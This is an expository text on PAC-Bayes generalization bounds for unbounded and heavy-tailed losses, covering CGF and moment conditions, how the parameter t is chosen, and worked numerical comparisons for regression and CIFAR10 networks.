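1. For each whole number k from 1 to n, pretend that the divergence is k and find the t that is best for that value. The data play no part in this, so we can do it in advance.
2. Apply Banerjee and Montúfar's bound once for each k, with δ/n in place of δ. The probability that any of the n bounds fails is then at most δ.
3. After training, round the divergence up to a whole number and use the bound for that k.

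Rounding up adds at most 1 to the divergence, so for every posterior with KL(ρ‖π) ≤ n,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + inf_t { (KL(ρ‖π) + 1 + ln(n/δ))/(nt) + ψ(t)/t },

where inf_t means the smallest value over all allowed t. The method needs no formula for the best t and works for any ψ and any units.

For a divergence above n, this version gives no finite bound on an unbounded loss. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also prove a version that covers every divergence by giving each k a share of δ proportional to 1/k². It replaces 1 + ln n with about 1.5 + 2 ln(KL(ρ‖π) + 1). Intervals that grow by a factor of e can reduce the extra term to ln(2 + ln n), but they multiply the divergence by up to e. With a divergence of 100, that would raise the added amount from 0.150 to about 0.235.

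### Averaging the CGF over the posterior

The theorem of Casado and colleagues removes the need for a grid and also changes how the CGF enters the bound. It starts from the Cramér–Chernoff inequality, which for a single predictor follows from Markov's inequality with the best possible t:

P(L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n·I_h(a)), where I_h(a) = sup_t {ta − Λ_h(t)}.

Here sup_t means the largest value over all t ≥ 0, and I_h is the Cramér transform of h. For a single predictor and a fixed a, we can choose the best t because the choice doesn't depend on the data.

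The inequality implies that n·I_h(L(h) − L̂(h)) exceeds any number c with probability at most exp(−c), whatever the predictor and the data distribution. The exponential of such a variable may have an infinite average, but a slightly smaller multiple does not. For any m < n,

E_S[exp(m·I_h(L(h) − L̂(h)))] ≤ n/(n − m).

With m = n − 1, the right-hand side is n. The change of measure and Markov's inequality, applied to φ(h) = (n − 1)·I_h(L(h) − L̂(h)), then give

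(n − 1)·E_ρ[I_h(L(h) − L̂(h))] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ).

By its definition, I_h(a) is at least ta − Λ_h(t) for every t. Substituting this and rearranging gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ and every t at once,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/((n − 1)t) + E_ρ[Λ_h(t)]/t.

We can now choose t exactly after training, without a grid, but this adds a ln n term. For a 0-or-1 loss, the Cramér transform is the binary divergence, and the proof gives a version of the Langford–Seeger bound. For the spam filter, this version limits the error rate to 0.0895 instead of 0.0887.

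If we fix m = 0.99n instead of n − 1, the same proof replaces ln n with the constant ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and the rest of the term grows by 1%.

The table compares these methods for a sub-Gaussian loss with σ = 1, n = 10,000, a divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05.

| How we choose t | Amount added to the empirical risk |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/√n | 1.035 |
| Best value, chosen afterwards at no cost (not justified by the proof) | 0.144 |
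| Squared gap, for sub-Gaussian losses only | 0.147 |
| Casado and colleagues, with m = 0.99n | 0.147 |
| Grid of Banerjee and Montúfar, with α = 1.01 | 0.148 |
| Casado and colleagues, with m = n − 1 | 0.150 |
| Partition of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | 0.150 |
| Powers of e | 0.151 |

All the valid methods that adapt t are within about 5% of the unjustified one. An error in σ matters far more, because doubling σ doubles every entry below the first.

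The more important feature of the theorem is that the CGF enters as E_ρ[Λ_h(t)], an ordinary average over the posterior. In the general theorem, φ contains only the gap between the risks, so the CGF appears after the change of measure as ln E_π[exp(nΛ_h(t))], an exponential average that gives heavy weight to the worst predictors in the prior. Casado and colleagues subtract the CGF inside φ, before the change of measure, so it is averaged over the posterior instead.

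The idea is older for a single fixed t. Banerjee and Montúfar quote a 2006 theorem by Tong Zhang that uses φ(h) = n(t(L(h) − L̂(h)) − Λ_h(t)). The average of exp(φ(h)) over samples is exactly 1 for every h, so the bound has ln(1/δ) with no extra logarithm. Casado and colleagues extend the idea by letting t depend on the data.

We can check what the change costs by applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to nΛ_h(t):

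n·E_ρ[Λ_h(t)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(nΛ_h(t))].

For a fixed t, moving the average to the posterior therefore adds at most one copy of the divergence, and it can make an infinite bound finite.

### Linear regression again

Squared error with a Gaussian prior is such a case. With Gaussian data, Λ_w(t) is at most t²v_w², where v_w = σx²‖w − w*‖² + σε² is the variance of the error. Unlike the exponential average over the prior, the average of v_w² over a Gaussian posterior is always finite, so the theorem of Casado and colleagues allows every t. With the best one, the bound is

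L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + 2·√(E_ρ[v_w²]·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

In the reply-time example, the posterior centred on w* has E_ρ[v_w²] = 2.26 and a divergence of 100. The bound adds 0.32 square minutes for n = 10,000 messages and 0.032 for a million. At n = 10,000, the best t is 0.07, which corresponds to λ ≈ 700. With the same prior and posterior, the general theorem adds more than 206 for every n, because the exponential average over the prior is infinite for λ ≥ 0.5.

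But we don't know E_ρ[v_w²]. Since v_w is also the risk of w, the bound on the average risk contains the average squared risk. A crude upper limit on the average squared risk from some other source would be enough. Even if that limit were 100 times too high, the bound would add 3.2 square minutes, much less than the risk of 20.4 from always predicting the average.

### One constant for every network

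The older bounds need a ψ that holds for all predictors. Casado and colleagues tested how realistic this is with four versions of a small InceptionV3 neural network, which has 1.8 million weights and sorts photographs from the standard CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. They used test images to estimate the variance of the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

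| Network | Test accuracy | Test log-loss | Variance of the log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 0.65 | 3.58 |
| Training with an L2 penalty (a penalty on large weights) | 86.6% | 0.49 | 2.21 |
| Training on randomly shuffled labels | 10.1% | 5.52 | 12.6 |
| All weights zero | 10.0% | 2.30 | 0 |

The network with zero weights gives every class a probability of one tenth, so its loss is always ln 10 ≈ 2.30, with zero variance. The network trained on shuffled labels often gives a wrong class high probability, so its loss varies widely.

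A sub-Gaussian factor σ² is never smaller than the variance, because the CGF is about t²/2 times the variance for small t. A single constant for these four networks must therefore be at least 12.6, their largest variance. For the network with the L2 penalty, whose variance is 2.21, this can make the added amount 2.4 times as large as it would be with a separate constant.

The problem is also worse than four networks can show. If we multiply the weights of a network's output layer by a large factor, its loss on misclassified images grows roughly in proportion to that factor, and the variance of the loss grows roughly with its square. So no finite σ² holds for every setting of the weights, and the sub-Gaussian bound with one constant does not apply to the whole class.

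In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR10, the sub-Gaussian bound was 5.17 and a bound based on a general CGF condition was 5.08. Both hardly fell during training and were well above 2.30, the network's test loss before training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that minimising these bounds is largely ineffective.

### A posterior that avoids erratic predictors

Casado and colleagues let the limit depend on the predictor, so that Λ_h(t) ≤ ψ(h, t). Their theorem then holds with E_ρ[ψ(h, t)] in place of E_ρ[Λ_h(t)]. If the loss of h is sub-Gaussian with its own factor σ(h)², the amount added is

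√(2·E_ρ[σ(h)²]·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

This also changes which posterior is best. For a fixed t, the bound is smallest for

ρ(h) ∝ π(h)·exp(−(n − 1)·(t·L̂(h) + ψ(h, t))),

where ∝ means that we rescale the right-hand side to make the probabilities add up to 1. Without ψ(h, t), or with the same ψ for every h, this is a Gibbs distribution, as in the first section. The extra term lowers the probability of predictors whose loss varies a lot.

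The networks trained with and without the L2 penalty both classify at least 99.9% of their training images correctly, so the training data barely separate them. But at t = 0.1, with the measured variances, ψ(h, t)/t is about 0.11 for the network with the penalty and 0.18 for the other. This difference of 0.07 has the same effect on the new posterior as an equal difference in training loss, so the posterior favours the network with the penalty, which also does better on the test images.

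The same formula can reproduce ordinary L2 regularisation. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ never has squared length above M, and that the network with zero weights has a constant loss. The loss of θ then lies in an interval of length 2√M·‖θ‖, and Hoeffding's lemma gives ψ(θ, t) = t²M‖θ‖²/2. The extra term in the posterior is now a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and the amount added to the empirical risk is

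√(2M·E_ρ[‖θ‖²]·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

Casado and colleagues state this bound, but they derive it from a limit on the CGF that is four times larger, which would double the result. The assumption is strong for neural networks. In a multilayer network, the gradient for one layer grows with the weights of the others, so M is infinite unless we restrict the weights.

### When these bounds can be computed

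A bound of this kind is empirical if we know, before seeing the sample, a function ψ that upper-bounds the CGF under every data distribution we consider possible. With a single ψ for all predictors, this has to hold for every predictor in the prior, but with the posterior average it only has to hold for the predictors the posterior gives weight to, and the others need only a finite risk if the loss is non-negative. If σ², c or v_w is defined only through the unknown distribution, the bound is an oracle bound, even when we can prove the constant is finite.

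Suppose that ‖x‖ ≤ 10 in the reply-time example. The absolute error of w minus the absolute error of the prediction 0 then lies between −10‖w‖ and 10‖w‖, so we can take ψ(w, t) = 50t²‖w‖² and calculate the average of ‖w‖² over the posterior. With n = 10,000, this part of the bound adds 6.7 minutes. Averaging over the prior, as in the previous section, gave 17 minutes even with a good λ.

For squared error with ‖x‖ ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 50, the exponential average over a Gaussian prior is infinite, but the posterior average of the squared ceiling (10‖w‖ + 50)⁴ is finite. The resulting bound adds about 670 square minutes for n = 10,000 and 7 for n = 100 million. It is far too loose for ordinary sample sizes, but we can compute it, and the added amount goes to zero as n grows.

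Other assumptions reduce the number of unknown constants without removing them all. Casado and colleagues assume that Λ_h(t) is at most (C/2)t² times the average squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is true for some C if, for example, the data distribution is Gaussian. They estimated C ≈ 0.005 from test data for their three trained networks, but they say they can't check the condition for every setting of the weights. If C is known and the gradients have a known ceiling, they can replace that average with its value on the training sample, which makes the bound empirical.

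For sub-gamma losses, *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) instead compares the empirical and population risks through the KL divergence between two gamma distributions that have those risks as their means. The learner needs to know only the shape of the gamma distribution, not its scale. For squared error with Gaussian errors, the shape is always 1/2, but the learner has to know that the errors are Gaussian to use this.

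Replacing σ² with the variance of the training losses does not guarantee that the bound holds, because no sample can give a reliable upper limit on the true variance, as the third section explained.

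## Bounds that need only a second or lower moment

The conditions in the previous section limit the CGF, which depends on every moment of the loss. A weaker assumption limits only one moment, such as the average squared loss E[loss²]. If the loss is never negative, this is enough for a bound that still contains KL(ρ‖π) and ln(1/δ). This is surprising at first, because bounds with a KL term normally rely on exponential moments.

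### Why the KL divergence needs exponential moments

For a non-negative function f of the predictor and any c > 0, the change of measure gives

E_ρ[f] ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(c·f)])/c.

If the average of exp(c·f) under the prior is infinite for every positive c, this inequality gives no finite bound. No other inequality based only on KL divergence could replace it, because a posterior very close to the prior in KL divergence can then have an arbitrarily large average of f.

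Suppose that under the prior f exceeds u with probability u⁻³, for every u ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its second moment is 3, but every exponential moment is infinite. Let ρ draw from the prior with probability 1 − α, and from the prior conditioned on f > u with probability α. The KL divergence of ρ from the prior is at most 3α·ln u, and the average of f under ρ is at least αu. If we choose α to keep the divergence at or below 0.01, the average can still be at least 240 for u = 10⁶ and at least 160,000 for u = 10⁹.

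The same is true of any such f. The supremum of c·E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π) over posteriors ρ is ln E_π[exp(c·f)], which is infinite for every c > 0. So for every c there is a posterior ρ whose average of f is arbitrarily large and at least KL(ρ‖π)/c. If its divergence exceeds ε, mixing ρ into the prior with a small weight brings the divergence down to at most ε and leaves an average of at least ε/c. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the average of f is unbounded even among posteriors with divergence at most ε. The risk of a linear model under a Laplace prior on the weights is one such f.

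### Divergences that pair with ordinary moments

Let r(h) be the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density. The average of f under ρ is the prior average of r·f, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_ρ[f] ≤ √(E_π[r²])·√(E_π[f²]).

The first factor is √(1 + χ²(ρ‖π)), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It penalises large density ratios much more than the KL divergence does. For the mixture above with u = 10⁶, the KL divergence is 0.01 and the chi-squared divergence is about 6 × 10¹⁰.

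Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj built a PAC-Bayes bound on this idea in 2018. Take f = |L − L̂|. For a fixed h, the average of f² over samples is the variance of the loss divided by n. Let V be the average of that variance over the prior. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every posterior,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √(V·(1 + χ²(ρ‖π))/(nδ)).

Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, restates the general theorem, which uses Hölder's inequality to pair the q-th moment of the gap with the p-th moment of r, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The bound needs only V < ∞ and does not require independent losses in its general form, but it has two costs:

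- It contains 1/δ where the classical bounds contain ln(1/δ). Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes the added amount ten times larger.
- The chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL(ρ‖π)) − 1. With a KL divergence of 100, n = 10,000, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds more than 10²⁰. To add less than 1, it needs a KL divergence below 6.2.

The inequality depends on 1/δ because it limits the gap between L̂ and L in both directions. A single very large training loss can push L̂ far above L, and for heavy-tailed losses the probability of this shrinks only polynomially. An upper bound on the risk only needs to limit how far L can exceed L̂.

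### The second-moment bound for non-negative losses

Rivasplata and colleagues use this one-sidedness in a short derivation. For every x ≥ 0,

exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

Put x = t × loss and average over one example. With S(h) = E[loss²] for the predictor h, this gives

E[exp(−t × loss)] ≤ 1 − tL(h) + t²S(h)/2 ≤ exp(−tL(h) + t²S(h)/2),

and therefore Λ_h(t) ≤ t²S(h)/2. The first inequality is the only step that uses non-negativity. It fails for negative x: at x = −10 the left-hand side is about 22,000 and the right-hand side is 61.

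If S(h) is at most M for every predictor, the general theorem gives

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(nt) + (t/2)·M.

Rivasplata and colleagues state this result for one fixed learning rule, but the change of measure extends it to all posteriors at once. With the best t, the added term is √(2M(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n). We must either fix t in advance or accept a looser bound for choosing it afterward, as in the previous section.

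If a reply-time predictor has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one minute, its squared error has second moment 3. With n = 10,000, a divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.25 square minutes. It adds the same amount for a loss that exceeds u with probability u⁻³, even though that loss has an infinite third moment.

Requiring a finite supremum over all predictors is restrictive. In linear regression with Gaussian data, for example, S(w) is 3v_w², which is unbounded when the weights are unconstrained. Subtracting nt²S(h)/2 from the exponent before the change of measure, as Casado and colleagues do with the CGF, replaces M with the posterior average E_ρ[S(h)]. For Gaussian data, the resulting bound adds about 22% more than the one based on the exact Gaussian limit t²v_w².

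Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that S(h) equals the variance plus L(h)² and so can be much larger than the variance. If a loss has mean 100 and variance 1, then S is 10,001, and in the same setting the bound adds 14.4 instead of the 0.14 that a variance of 1 would give. For accurate predictors, S is close to the variance. It is about 2.45 for the small InceptionV3 network with an L2 penalty, only slightly above the variance, but about 43 for the network trained on shuffled labels, more than three times the variance.

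### Computing part of the second moment from the sample

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, list the usual faults of bounds for unbounded losses: polynomial dependence on 1/δ, terms that do not shrink with n, and parameters that the learner must choose before seeing the data. Several refinements of the second-moment bound address the last fault and reduce how much must be known.

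They start from an inequality that holds for every x, positive or negative:

exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3.

With x = t(L(h) − loss), averaging over one example removes the linear term. If the loss is non-negative, the same steps as before lead to

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(nt) + (t/6)·(Ŝ(ρ) + 2S(ρ)).

Here Ŝ(ρ) is the average squared loss on the training sample, which we can compute, and S(ρ) is the unknown average squared loss on new data. Both are averages over the posterior, so the bound no longer contains a supremum. If Ŝ(ρ) and S(ρ) are equal, the last term is (t/2)·S(ρ), as before. We can now compute a third of that term from the data, but we still need an upper limit from outside the sample for the other two thirds.

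Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj proved a second-moment bound in 2023 that holds for every n simultaneously. For each predictor, multiply the exponentials for the first k examples. Given the past, each new factor averages at most 1, so the product is a supermartingale, a random sequence that never rises on average. Averaging it over the prior preserves this property. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to such sequences, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The learner can therefore check the bound after every new example and stop at any time. The argument also allows each example to depend on earlier ones.

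*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* applies the same approach to limits on the CGF and limits on moments. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, both works require the learner to choose parameters before seeing the data. This can loosen the bound when n varies. In the reply-time example, the best t for 10,000 messages is 0.083. With a million messages, the bound adds 0.126 if t stays at 0.083, compared with 0.025 at the best t for that sample size.

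A simpler way to cover all sample sizes at once is to apply any ordinary bound at each n with 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ, since these probabilities add up to δ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call this result folklore. At n = 10,000, using the smaller δ raises the added amount by about 9%, and t may differ for each n. The result doesn't cover dependent examples unless the original bound does.

**Averaging over t.** Ilja Kuzborskij and Csaba Szepesvári removed t in 2019 with the method of mixtures. The method needs two random quantities A and B for which the average of exp(tA − t²B²/2) is at most 1 for every real t. By the inequality above, A = n(L(h) − L̂(h)) and B² = (n/3)·(Ŝ(h) + 2S(h)) are such a pair. (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári built theirs from the Efron–Stein estimate of variance, which measures how much a result changes when we replace one example with a fresh one.) If we average over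 a Gaussian distribution of t before applying the change of measure, t disappears and the bound adds

√( (b + c)·(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) + ln(1 + b/c))/n ), with b = (Ŝ(ρ) + 2S(ρ))/3.

The number c > 0 comes from the width of the Gaussian, and we have to fix it in advance. In the reply-time example, where b = 3, c = 0.1 adds 0.255 and c = 3 adds 0.35, compared with 0.249 for the best t.

**No parameter at all.** Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues instead divide up the possible outcomes, as they do for the CGF, and find the best t for each part. Provided that (Ŝ(ρ) + 2S(ρ) + 1)·KL(ρ‖π) is at most n, their bound adds

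√( (2/3)·(Ŝ(ρ) + 2S(ρ) + 1)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ′(n)/δ))/n ), where ξ′(n) = 2en(n + 1)²·ln(en).

For n = 10,000, ln ξ′(n) is about 31.6, and the added amount in the example is 0.30. The learner chooses only the units of the loss, which matter because of the "+ 1". If we measure the same errors in hours, the bound adds the equivalent of 341 square minutes. If we measure them in seconds, the condition fails and there is no finite bound.

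### Replacing the average loss

All these bounds keep the ordinary average L̂, which is safe but can be wasteful. One loss of a million among 10,000 raises L̂, and with it the bound, by 100. Holland replaces the average with an estimate that dampens large losses:

L̃(h) = (s/n)·Σᵢ g(loss of h on example i / s),

where g(u) = u − u³/6 for u between 0 and √2, and g(u) stays at 2√2/3 for larger u. The scale s depends on the second moment, through s² = n·S(h)/(2·ln(1/δ)). With S = 3, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, s is about 71. A loss of 3 hardly changes, while any loss above 100 counts as 67. The loss of a million then adds less than 0.01 to the estimate.

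For a single predictor, L̃(h) lies within √(2S(h)·ln(1/δ)/n) of the risk with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This two-sided bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ), which the ordinary average can't achieve for every loss with a finite second moment. Holland also shows how to replace the second moment with something near the variance by estimating the mean roughly from some of the data, subtracting it from the rest, and applying the estimator to the shifted values.

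The PAC-Bayes version is weaker. It assumes known limits M₂ and M₃ on the second and third moments of every predictor's loss. Up to a term of order 1/n, it adds

(1/√n)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ½·ln(8πM₂/δ²) + M₂ + ν − 1),

where ν is the prior average of exp(√n·(L − L̃)) divided by the prior average of exp(L − L̃). In the example, the terms other than ν already come to 1.07, mostly because the proof fixes λ at √n. We can compute L̃ from the sample if we know M₂, but ν contains the true risk of every predictor in the prior. Holland acknowledges that ν may grow with n and spoil the convergence, and sees no way to avoid it within this kind of proof.

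### Splitting the loss at a threshold

We can also reuse the classical bounds by splitting the loss at a level a:

loss = min(loss, a) + (the amount by which the loss exceeds a).

The first part lies in [0, a], so a classical bound applies with B = a. A moment limits the average of the second part. For the second moment, (x − 2a)² ≥ 0 gives x − a ≤ x²/(4a), so the average excess is at most S/(4a). For a moment of order p > 1, with m_p an upper limit on E[loss^p], the average excess is at most

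k_p·m_p/a^(p−1), where k_p = (1/p)·((p − 1)/p)^(p−1).

Without this second term, the guarantee would cover only the clipped loss.

The method goes back to Alquier's doctoral thesis of 2006, and *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* develops it further. For the clipped part it uses a version of the Langford–Seeger bound due to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. Write C for KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ), and L̂_a for the empirical risk of the clipped loss. Then for every posterior and every γ > 1 at once,

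L(ρ) ≤ γ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·L̂_a(ρ) + γ·a·C/n + k_p·m_p/a^(p−1).

Raising the level a increases the second term and decreases the third. They balance when a is of order (m_p·n/C)^(1/p), which makes both of order m_p^(1/p)·(C/n)^((p−1)/p). This rate is 1/√n for p = 2 and n^(−2/3) for p = 3, and it approaches 1/n as p grows. Alquier's original choice, λ = √n, gives only 1/√n however many moments are finite. The note also gives a version that holds for all levels a simultaneously, with the divergence multiplied by 1.1 and a constant added.

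Suppose that the posterior makes no errors on the training messages, and that we know limits of 3, 15 and 105 on the second, third and fourth moments. (These are the moments of the squared error when the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1.) With a divergence of 100, δ = 0.05 and the best level a fixed in advance, the bounds on the risk are:

| n | Two moments | Three moments | Four moments |
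|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.107 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0182 | 0.0057 | 0.0035 |

These rates apply only when the training loss is close to zero. The factor in front of L̂_a is above 1, for example 1.39 for γ = 2, and a larger γ brings it closer to 1 but increases the second term. If the training loss stays positive, the gap between the bound and the empirical risk shrinks only like n^(−1/3) with two moments, and never faster than 1/√n. For a reply-time predictor with an empirical risk of 1 and a million messages, splitting the loss adds about 0.11, whereas the simple second-moment bound adds 0.025.

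The note's formulas discard losses above a instead of capping them at a, but its calculation of the excess omits a times the probability that the loss exceeds a. The result for p = 2 still holds, and for larger p the constant 1/(p − 1) should be 1. The rates don't change, and the capped version given earlier avoids the problem.

The same note derives a bound that needs a limit σ² on the variance rather than on the second moment. It writes the second moment as the variance plus the squared risk, puts this into the bound for p = 2, and solves for the risk:

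L(ρ) ≤ (γ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·L̂(ρ) + 2σ√D)/(1 − 2√D),

where D is γ/n times 1.1·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(20eπ²√n/δ), and 2√D must be below 1. The note compares this with the bound of Alquier and Guedj for n = 10,000, δ = 0.025, σ = 1, an empirical risk of 0.025 and a chi-squared divergence of 200, which allows a KL divergence of at most 5.3. With γ = 1.58, the new bound gives 0.17 and the older one gives 0.92.

A limit on a moment of the loss can hold for the learned predictor even when it fails for the whole class. Suppose that the data lie in an interval of length 1 whose position we don't know, and that the learner predicts the sample average. Its squared error never exceeds 1, although other predictions could have arbitrarily large errors. But this argument requires knowledge of both the data and the algorithm, which, according to the note, might limit the risk directly.

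### Fewer than two moments

Some losses have a finite mean but an infinite variance. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, treat non-negative losses with a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2. The starting point is an extension of the inequality that Rivasplata and colleagues use. For x ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2,

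exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p.

Gholamali Aminian had already proved an exponential bound for the average of independent losses under this condition, also in 2026, and a version for finite sets of predictors. Eshima and colleagues extend it to infinite sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2·Rad + m_p^(1/p)·( (p/(p − 1))·ln(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p),

where m_p is the largest p-th moment in the class. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of the best-matching predictor can follow random plus and minus signs attached to the examples.

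The proof considers the largest gap L(h) − L̂(h) over the class. Changing one example raises this gap by at most 1/n times the loss of a single predictor on the original example, and that predictor depends only on the other examples. A moment bound for each predictor is therefore enough, even if the largest loss over the class behaves much worse.

This is a uniform bound, with no prior or posterior. Its complexity term depends on the size of the whole class, whereas the one in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far the posterior is from the prior. The moment condition alone doesn't make the Rademacher complexity finite, and for linear regression with unconstrained weights both m_p and the complexity are infinite.

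The scalar inequality also fits the general theorem, however. It gives Λ_h(t) ≤ t^p·m_p(h)/p, where m_p(h) is the p-th moment for the predictor h. Subtracting this limit inside the exponent, as with S(h), leads to a PAC-Bayes bound that adds

(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(nt) + (t^(p−1)/p)·E_ρ[m_p(h)].

With the best t, the added amount is of order n^(−(p−1)/p). For example, a loss that exceeds u with probability u^(−1.8) for u ≥ 1 has mean 2.25, infinite variance, and a moment of order 1.5 equal to 6. With a divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05, the added amount is 1.04 for n = 10,000 and 0.22 for n = 1,000,000. As p approaches 1, the exponent goes to 0 and the added amount no longer shrinks with n, which is consistent with the earlier result that a finite mean alone is not enough for a bound.

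### The moment bounds compared

In every row the unknown quantity depends on the data distribution, so all of these are oracle bounds.

| Bound | Assumption | Divergence | Rate in n | Unknown quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alquier and Guedj | Finite variance, averaged over the prior | Chi-squared | 1/√n, multiplied by 1/√δ | Prior average of the variance |
| Rivasplata and colleagues | Non-negative loss, second moment at most M for every predictor | KL | 1/√n | M |
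| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári; Haddouche and Guedj | Finite second moment | KL | 1/√n (for a suitable t in the second case) | Second moment on new data; the training part is known |
| Holland | Second and third moments limited for every predictor | KL | 1/√n if ν stays bounded | M₂, M₃ and ν |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | Finite second moment | KL | √(ln n/n) | Second moment on new data; the training part is known |
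| Split at a level a | Non-negative loss, p-th moment at most m_p | KL | n^(−(p−1)/p) if the training loss is near zero | m_p |
| Split at a level a, variance version | Non-negative loss, variance at most σ² | KL | √(ln n/n) if the training loss is near zero | σ² |
| Eshima and colleagues | Non-negative loss, p-th moment at most m_p, with 1 < p ≤ 2 | None (Rademacher complexity) | n^(−(p−1)/p), plus the complexity | m_p and the complexity |

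## Where the unknown constant can come from

Every bound in the last two sections requires us to supply one quantity, such as σ², M or m_p. It can come from knowledge of the problem, from an estimate, or from an assumption about the shape of the loss distribution but not its scale. If none of these is available, we can still use the bound to choose a posterior.

### What a wrong constant does to the result

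With n = 10,000, a KL divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a sub-Gaussian loss adds about 0.15σ to the empirical risk. One analyst assumes σ = 1 and reports a gap of 0.15. Another assumes σ = 10 and reports 1.5 from the same data. The other inputs matter much less, as the bound of Casado and colleagues shows when we change one at a time:

| Change | Amount added to the empirical risk |
|---|---|
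| None (σ = 1) | 0.150 |
| δ = 0.0005 instead of 0.05 | 0.153 |
| KL divergence of 200 instead of 100 | 0.206 |
| n = 5,000 instead of 10,000 | 0.211 |
| σ = 10 instead of 1 | 1.50 |

We can't tell from the sample which analyst is right, because a loss too rare to appear in it can make σ as large as we like. For example, if one message in a million produces a loss of 500,000, the risk rises by 0.5, and the bound with σ = 1 is wrong on nearly all samples of 10,000 messages.

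One way to report the result is to give the value of σ at which the bound stops being useful. In the reply-time problem, always predicting the average has a risk of 20.4 square minutes. The bound for a predictor with an empirical risk of 1.5 is lower than that as long as σ is below (20.4 − 1.5)/0.15 = 126. A reader who knows something about reply times can then judge whether σ could be that large.

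### Constants known in advance

Vapnik (2006), in *A Method of Minimizing Empirical Risk for the Problem of Regression Estimation*, points out that classification has the necessary knowledge built in, because the loss can't exceed 1. In regression we have to add it. We can assume limits on the inputs and outcomes or a noise model, but knowing the noise alone isn't enough. In linear regression with Gaussian data, the bound contains the error variance v_w, which also depends on the distance from w to the true weights w*. Suppose we know that the variances of the inputs and the noise are at most 1 and that ‖w*‖ is at most 5. Then v_w is at most (‖w‖ + 5)² + 1, and we can average the square of this limit over the posterior. For the posterior centred on w*, the bound then adds about 19 square minutes with 10,000 messages and about 2 with a million, compared with 0.32 and 0.03 if we used the exact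 v_w.

In the best case, the learner designed the sampling and can calculate the constant. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, name importance weighting as a main use for moment bounds. Suppose we want a classifier's error rate on inputs with density p, but our labelled inputs have density q. We multiply each 0-or-1 loss by p(x)/q(x), so that the average weighted loss under q equals the error rate under p. If p is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and q a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.8, the weight has no maximum. But its average square under q is 1.21, so M = 1.21 bounds the second moment for every predictor, whatever the labels are. With n = 10,000 and a divergence of 100, the second-moment bound adds about 0.16, and every quantity in it is known. This depends on the choice of q, because the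 average square is infinite if the standard deviation of q is 0.7.

### Estimating the constant from the sample

If we don't know the second moment S, we might estimate it by the average squared loss on the sample, Ŝ. To keep the guarantee, we need an upper limit on S, not just an estimate. Finding one is the original problem again, with loss² in place of loss. The second-moment inequality applies to any non-negative quantity, so it applies to loss² too:

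S(ρ) ≤ Ŝ(ρ) + √(2·E[loss⁴]·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where E[loss⁴] is averaged over the posterior. We now need the fourth moment. We can bound that from the sample if we know the eighth, and so on.

Each step makes the result less sensitive to the constant we finally assume. For the table, we use the squared error of a predictor with standard Gaussian errors. This loss has second, fourth and eighth moments of 3, 105 and about 2 million. We set n = 10,000, the divergence to 100 and δ = 0.05, assume that the sample moments equal the true ones, and ignore the slight loosening from combining several bounds.

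| Moment we assume a limit for | Amount added if the limit is exact | Amount added if it is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Eighth | 0.34 | 0.45 |

So a cautious guess at a high moment can loosen the bound less than a cautious guess at a low one. But the last limit in the chain still has to come from outside the sample, and a rare loss could make the true moment far more than 100 times larger. Using lower moments doesn't remove this need. Aminian's *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses* covers losses with infinite variance but still needs a limit on a moment of order above 1.

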